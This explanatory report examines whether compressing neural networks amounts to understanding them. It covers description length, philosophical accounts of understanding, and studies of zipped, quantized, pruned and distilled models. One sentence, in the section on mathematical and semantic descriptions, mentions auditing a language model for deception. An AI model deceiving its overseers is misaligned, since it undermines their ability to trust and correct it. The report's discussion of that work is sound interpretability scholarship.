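# Compression versus comprehension in neural networks

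## What can be compressed in a neural network, and what counts as understanding it?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends mostly on a long list of numbers, called weights. A large language model has billions of them. Training adjusts the weights in small steps until the program does well on many examples. Someone with the weights can run the network, copy it and inspect every number, but will usually still have no idea how it works. Interpretability is the field that tries to find out. Many people in the field think that understanding a system goes with being able to describe it briefly, because someone who understands it can leave out any detail that follows from the others.

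*You May Want to Know About Locally Decodable Codes*, by Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, relays a question from the interpretability researcher Jake Mendel: if understanding is compression, why doesn't a ZIP file of the weights count as understanding? According to the post, ZIP saves more than any current interpretability technique is likely to (perhaps mostly because of how computers store numbers). The puzzle doesn't depend on the exact figure, because zipping a network teaches nobody anything about it.

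In this report, a description is any encoding from which someone can recover a network, its behaviour or its computation, exactly or approximately. An explanation is a description that also lets a person answer questions about the network, predict its behaviour in new cases or change it as intended. The ZIP file is a description, and the question is what else it would need to be an explanation.

When a network runs, each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the results and applies a simple nonlinear function, such as replacing negative values with zero. One run from input to output is called a forward pass, and the intermediate numbers are called activations. The weights stay fixed after training, while the activations change with every input. *Visualizing Weights* (2021) compares the weights to the machine instructions of a compiled program, which seems about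 right because they are complete and exact but very hard to read.

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so reading activations one neuron at a time rarely explains much. Researchers look instead for features, which are properties of the input that a network represents, usually as a direction in its activations (a particular pattern across many neurons). A network can store more features than it has neurons by letting the directions overlap, which is called superposition. A sparse autoencoder is meant to separate these features by rewriting the network's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that each entry will be a feature a person can name. Results so far are mixed. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* acknowledges a series of negative results and argues that sparse autoencoders are better for discovering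 unknown concepts than for acting on known ones.

### How to measure a description

A bit is one yes-or-no choice. Since n bits distinguish 2ⁿ possibilities, picking one item out of a million takes about 20 bits. A thing's description length is the number of bits its description uses in a stated code. Compression is lossless if one can recover the original exactly, as with a ZIP file, and lossy if one can recover only something close to it, as with most digital photographs.

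Every code also needs a decoder to turn the description back into the original object, and the decoder can contain information that the description's length doesn't count. A comment under Gietelink Oldenziel's post gives an example. Suppose a network contains a 2-by-2 block of weights with the entries 0.587785, −0.809017, 0.809017 and 0.587785. Stored as four 32-bit numbers, they take 128 bits. But the block rotates a point in the plane by 54 degrees (the comment gives 36 by mistake), and nine bits are enough to specify a whole number of degrees. Those nine bits are enough to recover the block only if the decoder already specifies that it is a rotation and how to build one from an angle.

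Fixing the decoder in advance stops people from moving bits into it at will. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of an object x is the length of the shortest program that outputs x on a fixed reference computer. Take a string of a million digits that runs 010101 and so on. Written out, it takes a million bits. The line of Python `print("01"*500000)` produces it in 18 characters, or 144 bits at eight bits per character, so on a reference computer that runs Python, K(x) is at most about 144. Another computer would give another number, though within limits. For any two reference computers U and V,

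|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c,

where c depends on how long a program it takes to make one computer imitate the other, and does not depend on x. For a huge object the constant hardly matters; for a small one it can swamp everything else. Alex Gibson, in a reply on *All of Matthias Dellago's Comments + Replies*, shows what goes wrong without a fixed language: a code that merely points to hypotheses stored elsewhere can give an enormously complicated hypothesis a length of one bit.

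Real data is seldom as tidy as the alternating string. Suppose a thousand of the million digits have flipped, at random places. The 144-bit program no longer works, but a two-part code copes well. It states a general hypothesis H and then the data D as encoded with the help of H, for a total length of

L(H) + L(D|H).

Here H is the alternating rule, which takes 144 bits, and L(D|H) is the length of a list of a thousand exceptions at 20 bits each, or 20,000 bits. The total is about 2 percent of the original million bits. With no hypothesis, L(D|H) would be the full million bits, and with a hypothesis that just copied out the string, L(H) would be. Minimum description length is the rule of choosing the hypothesis that gives the smallest total. Part of its appeal is that H seems to contain what is worth understanding, separate from the exceptions, but a small total doesn't guarantee that a person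 can read H.

### The weight file, the function, the trace and the procedure

People who talk about compressing a network can mean at least four things:

- the weight file, that is, the stored numbers themselves;
- the input-output function, meaning which output goes with which input, however the network gets there;
- the trace, the full record of the steps the network performs on given inputs, activations included;
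- the procedure that produced the network, with its code, its training data and its random choices.

Another commenter on Gietelink Oldenziel's post makes much the same division and notes that each level in some sense determines the next. The procedure produces the weights, and the weights, given the inputs, produce the trace and the outputs. A short description of the procedure is therefore also a short description, in Kolmogorov's sense, of the weights and the function, up to a constant.

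A network that computes a simple function can still have weights that are hard to compress. If the last layer's weights are all zeros, the network outputs zero for every input, yet its earlier layers might hold billions of random numbers that no compressor can shorten. Ordinary networks have a milder version of this problem. Shuffling the neurons within a hidden layer, along with their connections, doesn't change the function. For a layer of 1,000 neurons, the choice of ordering accounts for about 8,500 bits of the weight file that have no effect on behaviour.

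Two networks can also compute the same function with different traces. For example, one network could correctly add any two whole numbers from 0 to 99 by storing all 10,000 answers, while another could do it by adding digits and carrying. "It adds" completely describes the function of either network on those inputs, but it doesn't specify the method, which one would want to know before trying the networks on larger numbers.

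A method that shortens the description of the trace can even make the weight file larger. In his research agenda *Sparsify* (2024), Lee Sharkey argued that training an autoencoder to use few dictionary entries at a time makes for shorter descriptions. Erik Jenner, commenting on the agenda, couldn't see how, because the method ends up with more features than before and reproduces the network less accurately. Sharkey replied, in *All of Lee Sharkey's Comments + Replies*, that the thing to describe is the network together with a dataset. That comes close to describing the trace, which records which inputs meet which weights and what activations they produce across the data.

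Some invented numbers show how both of them could be right. Recording a layer's 1,000 activations at 16 bits each takes 16,000 bits per input. Suppose we instead use a dictionary of 16,384 entries, with 50 in use at a time. Naming an entry takes 14 bits and giving its strength perhaps 8, so the record shrinks to 1,100 bits per input. The dictionary itself contains 16,384 × 1,000 numbers, which add about 262 million bits at 16 bits each. Those bits are pure overhead for someone who only wants to store the network, but someone recording the trace saves more than that after roughly 17,600 inputs.

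The shorter record is lossy, so a fair comparison would also have to account for its errors. Sparsity alone is a poor target. If the dictionary had one entry for every input, each record would be tiny, but the dictionary would grow in step with the data. Jenner and Sharkey agreed that this would be no help. *Interpretability as Compression* says that naive tuning for accuracy and sparsity pushes in this direction by favouring extremely wide dictionaries.

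Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, whereas the trained network takes millions of weights to describe. The whole training procedure is longer than the code, because most of the information comes from the training data. Even with the data, finding out how the network behaves requires training it. The commenter who separated the levels compares this to a differential equation, ẋ = f(x), which may fit on one line although its solutions are complicated and take laborious integration to find.

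### Tests of understanding

There is no generally accepted definition of understanding, but understanding a network should let a person do things that having only a ZIP file of it would not. Suppose a researcher claims to have found the feature that represents a noun's gender in a language model that writes French and has to choose between *le* and *la*.

One test of understanding is whether a researcher can answer questions about the network, such as which part works out a noun's gender and whether that part also handles adjectives. Gietelink Oldenziel relies on this test because people who understand something can answer a specific question about it without going back over everything they know. Locally decodable codes are one attempt to make this idea precise.

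Another way to understand a network is to be able to predict what it will do in new cases, such as which article it will put before a rare noun in a sentence nobody has tried. Evaluations of sparse autoencoders mostly test this kind of prediction. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* describes the usual procedure, in which each dictionary entry gets a one-sentence explanation and the score is how well a language model can use that sentence to predict the entry's activation in new contexts.

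The researcher might also predict the effect of an intervention. The most common kind is ablation, which means switching off part of a network to see what changes, and Sharkey uses it as an example. If the label "noun gender" is right, ablating the feature should stop the model from matching articles to nouns but should not affect its arithmetic. Finally, the researcher might try to edit the model so that it treats one particular noun as feminine, without changing anything else.

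All of these tests need a rule about what the person may do. Someone with a ZIP file of the network can unpack it, run it on the new sentence and read off the article, or switch off neurons one by one and watch what happens. This gives perfect predictions without any understanding. Passing the tests is therefore evidence of understanding only when the person works from the description without running the network, or with far fewer runs than a blind search would need. Edits have a similar loophole, because further training on examples of the desired behaviour can change a network without anyone knowing what changed inside it.

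It also matters which of the four objects the questions are about, because someone can understand the procedure well and the trace hardly at all. Lillicrap and Kording argue that knowing the architecture, the learning rule and the loss function (the score that training tries to lower) is far more useful for future alterations than having the finished weights, which have little use beyond the task they already solve. People who know those three things can build variants and predict some of what will happen. But by Lillicrap and Kording's account, the same people couldn't say how the trained network tells a cat from a dog.

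### Mathematical and semantic descriptions

In his agenda, Sharkey distinguishes a mathematical description of a network, which breaks it into unlabelled parts (neurons, directions, dictionary entries), from a semantic description, a conceptual model of what each part does. The semantic description is part of what the ZIP file lacks. Validation then checks whether the labels predict behaviour, as in the ablation of the gender feature. Each description has its own length and accuracy, and improving one description doesn't necessarily improve the other. Sharkey thinks directions from standard matrix factorisations arguably give a shorter mathematical description than single neurons do, but each direction still mixes several meanings, so its semantic description is too long.

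Sharkey had been writing about "explanations" of a network and its dataset. When Jenner asked for a definition, Sharkey replaced the word with "description", reasoning that an explanation involves understanding and so requires a semantic description as well as a mathematical one. Jenner asked whether the network itself would count as a very long explanation of its behaviour on the data, and Sharkey said it would not. By that standard, a ZIP file of the network is not an explanation either, however small it is. It contains no semantic description and barely counts as a mathematical one, since its units are repeated strings of bytes, not anything the network computes with.

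Jenner wasn't satisfied, with some reason. To measure the length of a mathematical description, one must first decide which objects can be its parts, and he suspected that the result depended heavily on this decision. If any program is allowed, some program that looks nothing like a neural network very likely gives a shorter description than sparse autoencoders do. Sharkey granted that he had no formal definition. Jason Gross, another researcher in the thread, suggested defining an explanation as a formal proof, since a proof at least has a measurable length.

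Ryan Greenblatt doubted that a full account of a network could be short. For a 10-terabyte model, he would expect a manual of around 10 terabytes, or about ten million books the length of *Moby-Dick*. Sharkey found that reasonable, but thought how much detail is needed depends on the use. Auditing a model for deception might require explaining 0.0001 percent of the network, while interpretability methods that still work after developers train a model against them might require explaining very nearly all of it.

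## Why do many researchers connect understanding with compression?

Nobody could memorise a manual the length of ten million books, so a person who understood a 10-terabyte model would have to remember something much smaller and work out the rest when needed. The philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld thinks understanding in general works this way. His paper *Understanding as Compression* (2019) starts with his own logic students. Just after cramming for an exam, a student may be able to recite a 20- or 30-step derivation of De Morgan's laws (rules for moving "not" in and out of "and" and "or"). Wilkenfeld can't recite it, but he remembers some basic facts, rules and heuristics, and can rebuild the proof from them fairly easily.

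By Wilkenfeld's definition, one person understands an object better than another in a given context to the extent that she can generate more information about it, of a kind useful in that context, from an accurate representation with a shorter description. She also needs some sense of which information is relevant. Wilkenfeld measures the description's length with a two-part code, which counts both her general hypothesis and the specifics she has to remember. She is the decoder in this scheme, so she also needs a process for unpacking what she remembers.

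One of Wilkenfeld's fellow graduate students memorised an entire proof that a system of logic is sound, meaning that it never leads from truths to a falsehood. On an exam, he and a seasoned logician might have given the same answer. But if the student had forgotten a single step in the middle, even a trivial one, he would have been lost, whereas the logician could have filled the gap. She relies on memory too, since she would get stuck if she forgot the rules of the system or how induction works, but she can reconstruct far more of the proof from each thing she remembers.

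### Which compressions count?

A commentator suggested to Wilkenfeld that usefulness alone explains understanding, without compression. He replied that understanding involves applying stored information to new cases, so the ratio of stored information to new information should matter. It seems right that the new information matters. But his definition also implies that if two people can answer exactly the same questions, the one who has more information memorized understands less, which is less obvious. He does allow that people can both memorize something and store it in compressed form. For example, he knows the multiplication table up to 12 by heart and also understands multiplication as repeated addition.

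Another objection, closer to the ZIP file example, is that a compression can shorten a description without improving understanding. If a proof contains a string of similar symbols, someone could memorise a quick rule for that string and learn the rest by rote, without understanding the proof any better. Wilkenfeld agrees that not every compression improves understanding. But his definition is about persons, and he thinks it would be extremely surprising if any person could encode a proof that way, even if the method suits a computer. He thinks the compressions people find useful mostly do improve understanding. Sometimes even a surface pattern helps. Colour patterns are usually a very poor way to understand a painting, but knowing that the next patch is probably blue matters for understanding Picasso's *The Old Guitarist*.

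"Extremely surprising" may be too strong, because a cramming student could well notice that several lines in a row end with the same symbol. Still, the definition handles the ZIP file correctly. Wilkenfeld says that someone who only knows which button launches a program that makes extensive predictions doesn't understand much, because the program makes the predictions. The same goes for someone with a zipped network and a computer to run it on. But compression alone would not exclude the ZIP file or many other short descriptions. The definition excludes the ZIP file by requiring that a person do the unpacking, and the others by requiring that the description be useful.

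### Unification and short programs

Philosophers of science had been making a similar case for decades, mostly without measuring information in bits. In *Explanation and Scientific Understanding*, Friedman (1974) asked why the kinetic theory, which treats a gas as moving molecules, helps people understand gases. If it yielded only the Boyle-Charles law, which relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature, physicists would have replaced one unexplained fact with another. But the laws of mechanics it relies on also yield Graham's law of diffusion, the heat capacities of gases, Kepler's laws for the planets and Galileo's law for falling bodies. Friedman concluded that science increases understanding by reducing the number of independent phenomena that people have to accept as given.

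It is hard to decide what counts as one law. One could join the Boyle-Charles law, Graham's law, Galileo's law and Kepler's laws with "and", call the result a single law and claim to have unified physics. Friedman counts laws separately if there are sufficient grounds for accepting one that aren't sufficient for accepting the others, though he admits he has nothing very illuminating to say about what that means. Measuring description length avoids this particular problem, because joining laws with "and" doesn't shorten the description.

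Kitcher (1989), in *Explanatory Unification and the Causal Structure of the World*, counts patterns of argument instead of laws. A pattern might contain the line "Organisms homozygous for A develop P", with instructions to replace A with the name of a gene variant and P with a trait. One such pattern can yield conclusions about sickle-cell anaemia and many other conditions. A set of patterns unifies more if it yields more conclusions from fewer patterns. Kitcher also requires the patterns to be stringent, so that the arguments that fit them are genuinely alike, because otherwise one sufficiently loose pattern would fit every argument. A loose pattern resembles a hypothesis that is short only because it leaves everything to be encoded in the second part of a two-part code.

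Wilkenfeld accepts the central insight of these accounts but thinks they overlook whether people can use the result. He cites Paul Humphreys's objection that logic based on the Sheffer stroke is more unified than ordinary logic, with fewer connectives and axioms, but much worse for understanding. Wilkenfeld attributes this to the fact that most people can only memorise such a system by brute force.

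The mathematician Gregory Chaitin, who helped found algorithmic information theory, argues that comprehension is compression in *On the intelligibility of the universe and the notions of simplicity, complexity* (Chaitin, 2002). On this view, a scientific theory is a program that calculates the observations, and a smaller program is a better theory. He traces the argument to Leibniz, who noted that some rule will fit any world if the rule can be arbitrarily complicated, so saying that data follow a law means nothing unless the law is simpler than the data. This is a good reason to demand compression from anyone who claims to have found a pattern, but it doesn't show that a person who has the program will understand the data. Chaitin also deliberately ignores how long the program takes to run, and he wonders whether the emphasis on simplicity reflects people more than the universe.

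Others think that understanding is mainly seeing how things connect. Morales Carbonell (2023), in *Compressing Graphs*, tries to combine this idea with Wilkenfeld's. He models what a person understands as a graph, a set of points joined by lines, and requires that the person be able to work with it. Graphs often compress well. In a group of 100 people where all but three pairs know each other, one could list 4,947 acquaintances or say "everyone, except these three pairs". The second description is a two-part code, and its general part describes the group in a way a person can use.

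But Morales Carbonell warns that a more compressed graph can be worse for a given task. Computer scientists sometimes store a graph as a table with a cell for every pair of points, which makes it easy to check whether two points are joined but wastes space on pairs that aren't. A list of each point's neighbours contains the same information and can be much shorter, but it makes that check harder. He also separates compression from summary, which keeps only the features of interest and so depends on what somebody wants to know. Much of what people call understanding might be closer to summary than to compression.

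### Are compressible things easier to learn?

The psychologist Jacob Feldman (2000) tested a related idea on people in *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning*, using categories that a logical formula can define. He measured each category by the length of its shortest formula in literals, where a literal is one mention of a feature or its negation. "Has large nuclei" has length 1. "Has nuclei that are either large and shaded or small and unshaded" has length 4, because no shorter formula picks out the same things.

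In 1961 Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins studied categories that contain four of the eight objects made from three yes-or-no features. Feldman gives the shortest formulas for the six types of category as 1, 4, 6, 6, 6 and 10 literals long, which matches the order in which people found them difficult, with the middle three about equally hard. However, he searched for short formulas with approximate methods, and at least one of these lengths is wrong. He writes the third type as a′(bc)′ + ab′c, where the prime means "not" and the plus means "or". The formula a′c′ + b′c picks out the same four objects with only four literals. The third type therefore ties with the second, which people found easier, so the match isn't exact.

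Feldman's own experiment covered 41 types of category, with three or four features and two to four members in the smaller group. The 215 participants saw drawings of amoebas whose nuclei differed in features such as size, shape and shading. For 10 to 20 seconds, they saw a screen showing all the members of a "species" above all the non-members. Then they saw each amoeba again, one at a time, and said whether it belonged. Accuracy fell as the formulas got longer, and it was higher when the smaller group was labelled as the species. Together, formula length and this labelling effect explained about half of the variance (R² = 0.50).

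That is a strong result for such a simple measure, although Feldman says that much remains unexplained, and one wrong length suggests there may be others. The measure also depends on a language of "and", "or" and "not". If the language included "exclusive or" (one or the other but not both), the hardest of the six types would need only three literals instead of ten. Chater (2000) called Feldman's finding an important result in a restricted domain in his commentary *The logic of human learning*, and asked how far it might generalise. Fass and Feldman (2002) later found in *Categorization Under Complexity* that minimum description length also accounted well for how people learned a wide range of regular and irregular two-dimensional categories.

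Feldman's experiment shows that people learn compressible categories more easily. Participants saw only amoebas and no formulas, so the experiment doesn't show that a compressed description helps someone who reads it. It does give some reason to hope that people will find simple mechanisms in neural networks easier to understand once they have good examples of them.

### Compression as an explanatory virtue

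Interpretability researchers have taken up the philosophical argument. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, cite Wilkenfeld and conclude that good explanations compress observations by exploiting regularities in them. They wanted a way to choose between explanations because two groups studying the same algorithmic task had given inconsistent but apparently valid accounts of the same model. Their framework draws on four traditions in the philosophy of science to collect explanatory virtues, which are properties that reliably indicate that an explanation is true.

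They consider three virtues most important for choosing between explanations. These are simplicity, fruitfulness (success on data that weren't available when someone devised the explanation) and being hard to vary. An explanation E is hard to vary if no small edit to it raises the value of

log P(data | E) − k(E),

where P(data | E) is the probability that E gives to the observed data and k(E) is the complexity of E. With logarithms to base 2, −log P(data | E) is the number of bits an ideal code needs for the data once E is known. So, apart from the sign, this is the total length of a two-part code, and a hard-to-vary explanation is one that small edits can't make into a shorter code. Two of the three favoured virtues are therefore about compression, though fruitfulness isn't.

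Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply the framework to what they call the straightforward explanation of a network's output, which is the trace for that input. This explanation is accurate and complete, and is also a formal proof that the network gives that output. They still consider it a poor explanation because it compresses nothing, treats every input separately and predicts nothing new. They don't claim to know how to measure simplicity. Possible measures include the number of entities in an explanation, its length in bits and the length of the shortest program that generates it, and these may rank explanations differently. For sparse autoencoders, researchers have tried both the number of active entries and description length.

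### Necessary, sufficient or only evidence?

"Understanding is compression" could mean that compression is necessary for understanding, sufficient for it, or evidence of it. The case for necessity is the strongest, at least for complicated things. Wilkenfeld asks what the simplest mental state is that would be enough for a person to understand such a thing. When others say she understands it, they can't be crediting her with a state too complicated to fit in her mind, so the state must be simpler than the thing itself. Friedman and Chaitin also treat simplification as essential to scientific understanding, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi think it is hard to have a good explanation without simplicity.

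Wilkenfeld's argument shows only that the person must store less than the whole, and a summary that omits most of the whole would also meet that requirement. Understanding small things may not require compression. Wilkenfeld's six-year-old daughter understands that he was late because a meeting ran long, and that explanation contains nothing to unpack. He claims only that his spouse, who has been stuck in meetings before, understands it better.

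Almost no one who spells out the claim holds that compression is sufficient for understanding. Chaitin's slogan comes closest, but taken literally it implies that a good ZIP program understands everything it compresses. Friedman and Kitcher hold that unification is what makes something an explanation, but they count only particular savings, in independent laws or in stringent patterns of argument. Wilkenfeld denies that compression in general is sufficient, and Morales Carbonell's point about tasks also counts against the claim. In an appendix, Ayonrinde and Jaburi write that an explanation which is compressed but can't be consulted in small pieces "is not useful for human understanding".

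The claim that compression is evidence of understanding is more modest and fits most of these sources. Feldman's data support a version of it, since compressibility predicts how well people learn a category, though far from perfectly. Morales Carbonell says that compressing something requires the ability to detect patterns in it, so successful compression is a sign of that ability. By the same reasoning, a ZIP program that shrinks a weight file must have exploited some regularity in the file, though probably not one that researchers wanted to learn about.

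## Are zipped, pruned and distilled networks easier to understand?

### Zipped networks

A ZIP program shrinks a weight file by exploiting a regularity that is fairly easy to find. In the discussion under *You May Want to Know About Locally Decodable Codes*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth guessed that most of the reduction in size comes from the number format. Trained weights look roughly like random draws from a normal distribution (the bell curve), and the usual formats use more bits than necessary to store such numbers. The same discussion proposes testing this by zipping a trained network and an equally large set of random normal numbers to see whether they shrink by about the same amount.

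Half of this test can be done on paper. Most recent language models store each weight in a 16-bit format called bfloat16, which has one bit for the sign, eight for an exponent and seven for a fraction. The value of a weight is

± 2^(exponent − 127) × 1.fraction,

with the fraction in binary. The exponent gives the largest power of two that fits into the weight, and the fraction gives the position between that power and the next. For example, 0.15625 is 1.25 × 2⁻³, so its exponent is 124 and its fraction bits are 0100000.

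Eight bits allow 256 exponents, but normally distributed numbers use only a few of them often. If the standard deviation is 1, about 30 percent of the numbers have a size between 1/2 and 1, 27 percent between 1 and 2, 19 percent between 1/4 and 1/2, and 10 percent between 1/8 and 1/4. A code can give the common exponents short names and the rare ones long names. The average length of the best such code is the entropy,

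H = −Σ p log₂ p,

where p is the probability of each exponent. Here H comes to about 2.5 bits, and a different standard deviation barely changes it. The sign and the fraction are close to random, so they still need about 8 bits. That makes 10.5 bits out of 16, so an untrained network full of random normal numbers should shrink to about 66 percent of its size.

Trained networks shrink by almost exactly as much as random numbers do. *70% Size, 100% Accuracy* (Zhang, Sui and colleagues, 2025) reports an entropy of about 2.6 bits for the exponents of recent language models. Its format, DFloat11, reduces Llama-3.1-405B from 812 to 551 gigabytes, or 68 percent of its original size, and several smaller models to about 70 percent. *ZipNN* (Hershcovitch, Wood and colleagues, 2024) uses another method and reduces Llama 3.1 to 67 percent. *ZipServ* (2026) gives entropies between 2.57 and 2.74 bits,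 and reports that the seven most common exponents cover 96.4 percent of the weights in a Llama 3 model. The figure for normal random numbers would be about 97.5 percent, so trained weights compress no better than random ones, and perhaps slightly worse.

Hershcovitch and colleagues also shuffled a model's weights at random and compressed the exponents again. The compression ratio changed by at most 0.05 percent, even though shuffling ruins a network because the weights no longer connect the right neurons. The only regularity the compressor uses is how large weights usually are.

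Wentworth's guess therefore looks right for ordinary models. Hershcovitch and colleagues call the exceptions clean models. Some of these shrink to 42 percent of their original size, but the extra compression comes from rounding the weights after training, and it mostly disappears with further training. In any case, lossless compression leaves the network unchanged, and so no easier to understand.

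### Quantized networks

Lossy methods change the network, so they could in principle make it simpler. Quantization rounds the weights so that each takes fewer bits. With four bits, a weight can have only 16 values, usually multiplied by a scale that many weights share, and the file shrinks to about a quarter of its bfloat16 size.

*Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (Duan, 2026) tests whether features found in the original model are still there after rounding. Duan used two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, each with a sparse autoencoder that others had trained on the unrounded version. Duan ran the original and rounded versions of each model on the same text and compared how strongly each feature was active at each position. A feature counted as surviving if its activations in the two versions had a correlation above 0.9. Duan also measured perplexity, which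 is lower when a model predicts text better.

| Bits per weight | Features surviving, Pythia-70M | Features surviving, Gemma-2-2B | Change in perplexity, Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98% | 99% | +2.6% |
| 7 | 86% | 81% | −5.6% |
| 6 | 62% | 51% | +4.0% |
| 5 | 38% | 28% | +17.7% |
| 4 | 15% | 12% | +46.1% |

At six bits, Gemma predicted text nearly as well as before, but about half of its features no longer matched. Most of these were blurred, with correlations between 0.5 and 0.9. Features that had been strongly active somewhere in the text were much more likely to survive. In Gemma, 92 percent of the quarter with the highest peak activity survived, compared with 5 percent of the quarter with the lowest. I would not make much of the improvement in perplexity at seven bits, since perplexity got worse at eight.

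Duan's experiment shows that an explanation of the original model may not fit the rounded one. It doesn't show that the rounded model is harder to understand, because a new sparse autoencoder trained on it might find features that are just as readable. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025) counts the neurons that contribute substantially to a model's predictions. Quantization increased that number in smaller models and reduced it in some larger ones, so this study shows no consistent sign of simplification either.

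### Pruned networks

Pruning sets a network's less important weights to zero, usually starting with those already closest to zero. Engineers often then train the network further to recover lost accuracy. According to *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), researchers hoped as early as 1992 that pruning would make networks more interpretable, but have made limited progress. The hope was reasonable, because if nine out of ten connections are unnecessary, removing them should leave a reader with far fewer to examine.

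In *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, Frankle and Bau (2019) tested whether pruning makes ResNet-50, an image classifier, easier to interpret. They used network dissection, which compares the parts of an image where a unit is most active with the parts that people have labelled as, say, a dog or a striped texture. A unit counts as interpretable if the overlap is more than 5 percent of the two areas combined. The number of interpretable units stayed about the same until only 17 percent of the weights were left, and then fell along with accuracy. Frankle and Bau concluded that the weights that are unnecessary for accuracy are also unnecessary for interpretability.

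Scores for single units can also be misleading. In *Investigating the Effect of Network Pruning on Performance and Interpretability*, von Rad and Seuffert (2024) pruned another image classifier, GoogLeNet, and automatically scored how well example images indicate which other images will activate a unit. The scores had almost no correlation with the share of weights removed (0.092). Some networks that classified only 0.1 percent of images correctly also got high scores. Von Rad and Seuffert point out that a network that mostly distinguishes colours could have very predictable units and still be nearly useless.

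Both studies look at units one at a time, so they could miss a benefit from having fewer connections. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) studied circuits, sets of a network's parts that are enough to reproduce one of its behaviours. He pruned DeiT-III, an image classifier, by 70 and 90 percent. For each of 100 kinds of object, he searched for a small set of nodes that reproduced the model's yes-or-no decision about that object when he replaced every other node with its average activation. To make the comparison fair, he trimmed the circuits until they matched their own models equally well.

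By one measure, the weights became much more modular, meaning that they split more cleanly into groups with few connections between them. Zhang's modularity score rose from 0.27 to 0.54 after 70 percent pruning and to 1.03 after 90 percent. But the circuits took up a slightly larger share of the nodes, 15.0 percent in the original model and between 15.6 and 15.9 percent in the pruned ones. Since there are 74,160 nodes in total, the circuit for deciding whether a picture shows an alligator has over 11,000.

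These circuits do seem to contain weights the network needs to recognise each class. When Zhang pruned 70 percent of the weights without further training, accuracy on alligators fell from 92 to 48 percent. Restoring only the removed weights inside the alligator circuit brought it back to 92 percent. Across all 100 classes, restoring each class's own circuit recovered 93 percent of the lost accuracy, while restoring the same number of weights elsewhere recovered at most 42 percent. The claim that pruned circuits are slightly larger is less certain, because it weakened for one of the pruned models when Zhang changed how he switched nodes off. But none of the settings he tried made the pruned circuits clearly smaller.

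One could object to counting nodes, because the pruned circuits contain about three and nine times fewer weights, and someone tracing why a node is active would have fewer connections to check. Zhang replies that this is only because pruning removed weights everywhere, and that the circuits don't take up a smaller share of the weights that remain. So pruning doesn't single out a simpler mechanism, but it does leave less to trace. That may not help much, because a model of this size has about 86 million weights, and a typical circuit in the 90 percent pruned version would still have around two million.

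Zhang also gave an unpruned model the same further training. The training alone made the most relevant neurons less specific to their class, and it changed most of his measures of neurons, features and image regions at least as much as 70 percent pruning did. Comparing a pruned and retrained network only with the original therefore makes it easy to mistake the effects of retraining for those of pruning.

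*How Pruning Reshapes Features* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) trained new sparse autoencoders on pruned language models and looked for features that matched those of the originals. Its main finding is that rare features survive pruning better than common ones. After 30 percent pruning of Gemma 3 1B, 76 percent of the rarest fifth of features had a match, against 15 percent of the most common fifth. However, this pruning also raised the model's perplexity from 64 to 333, so the pruned model was much worse at predicting text than the original.

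Sparse autoencoders trained on the original and lightly pruned models shared 50 to 80 percent of their features, whereas two trained on the same model from different random starting points shared only 1 to 4 percent. Borobia and colleagues take this gap as evidence that the matches are genuine. But the autoencoders in each matched pair probably began from the same random numbers, in which case some features may match because neither copy moved far from its starting point. This could also explain why rare features, which get the least training, seem to survive best.

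*When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) examines when an old sparse autoencoder still works after pruning, which matters because training a new one takes a lot of compute. Borobia and colleagues found that an existing autoencoder for Gemma 3 still reconstructed activations well after 50 percent pruning with a method called Wanda. It missed 2.4 percent of the variance, up from 1.1 percent before pruning. They conclude that people who prune with Wanda can keep their old autoencoders. But they also report a perplexity of 34,020 for the pruned model, which means it could barely predict text. The autoencoder fit this broken model about as well as the working one, so it can't be used to learn much about what pruning did to the computation.

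### Distilled networks

Distillation trains a new network, the student, to imitate the outputs of an existing one, the teacher. The student usually learns from the probabilities the teacher assigns to all the possible labels. Given an image of a border collie, the teacher might assign most of the probability to "border collie", some to other dogs and almost none to "valley", which gives the student more information than the correct label alone would. The student is often smaller than the teacher, but it can be the same size or a different kind of model.

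Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, made use of that last possibility. In their tree, each branching point has a filter w and a number b, and sends an input x to the right with probability

p(x) = σ(xw + b),

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Each leaf at the bottom has a fixed list of probabilities for the possible answers. To classify an image, the tree uses the leaf that the image is most likely to reach. The explanation of that answer is the list of filters along the way, with the direction taken at each. For images, one can display the filters as pictures. One of them, for example, looks for the two areas that would close the gaps in a 3 and turn it into an 8.

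Frosst and Hinton trained a tree with eight levels to classify handwritten digits. It got 94.5 percent right when they trained it on the data directly, and 96.8 percent when they also used the predictions of a neural network, which got 99.2 percent. Distillation therefore closed about half of the accuracy gap between the tree and the network. The distilled tree's filters explain its own answers, but they are not evidence of how the network classifies digits. Frosst and Hinton say that the tree works in a completely different way, and it is 2.4 percentage points less accurate.

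*Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026) also distills neural networks into networks of logical operations, which people can read directly but which are hard to train. Distillation improved the logic networks' accuracy on 20 tabular datasets without increasing the computation needed to run them. The paper used distillation because of the training difficulty, and the logic networks would have been readable without it.

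Distilling into an ordinary neural network is a closer test of whether distillation itself helps. *On the Impact of Knowledge Distillation for Model Interpretability* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2023) used network dissection on ResNet-18, a small image classifier. The network had 275 units that matched a human concept when trained normally and 312 when trained with distillation. Han and colleagues think the teacher's information about which classes are similar helps the student focus on objects. They support this with a comparison to label smoothing, which mixes the correct label with equal probabilities for every class and so contains no information about similarity. It produced only 219 such units.

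Their explanation may be only partly right. Most of the gain was in units that match scenes, which rose from 41 to 74, while units that match objects rose only from 146 to 155. More importantly, the two networks being compared are the same size. When the teacher was also a ResNet-18, the student had 316 matching units, slightly more than with a larger teacher. So the improvement seems to come from the training signal rather than from compression.

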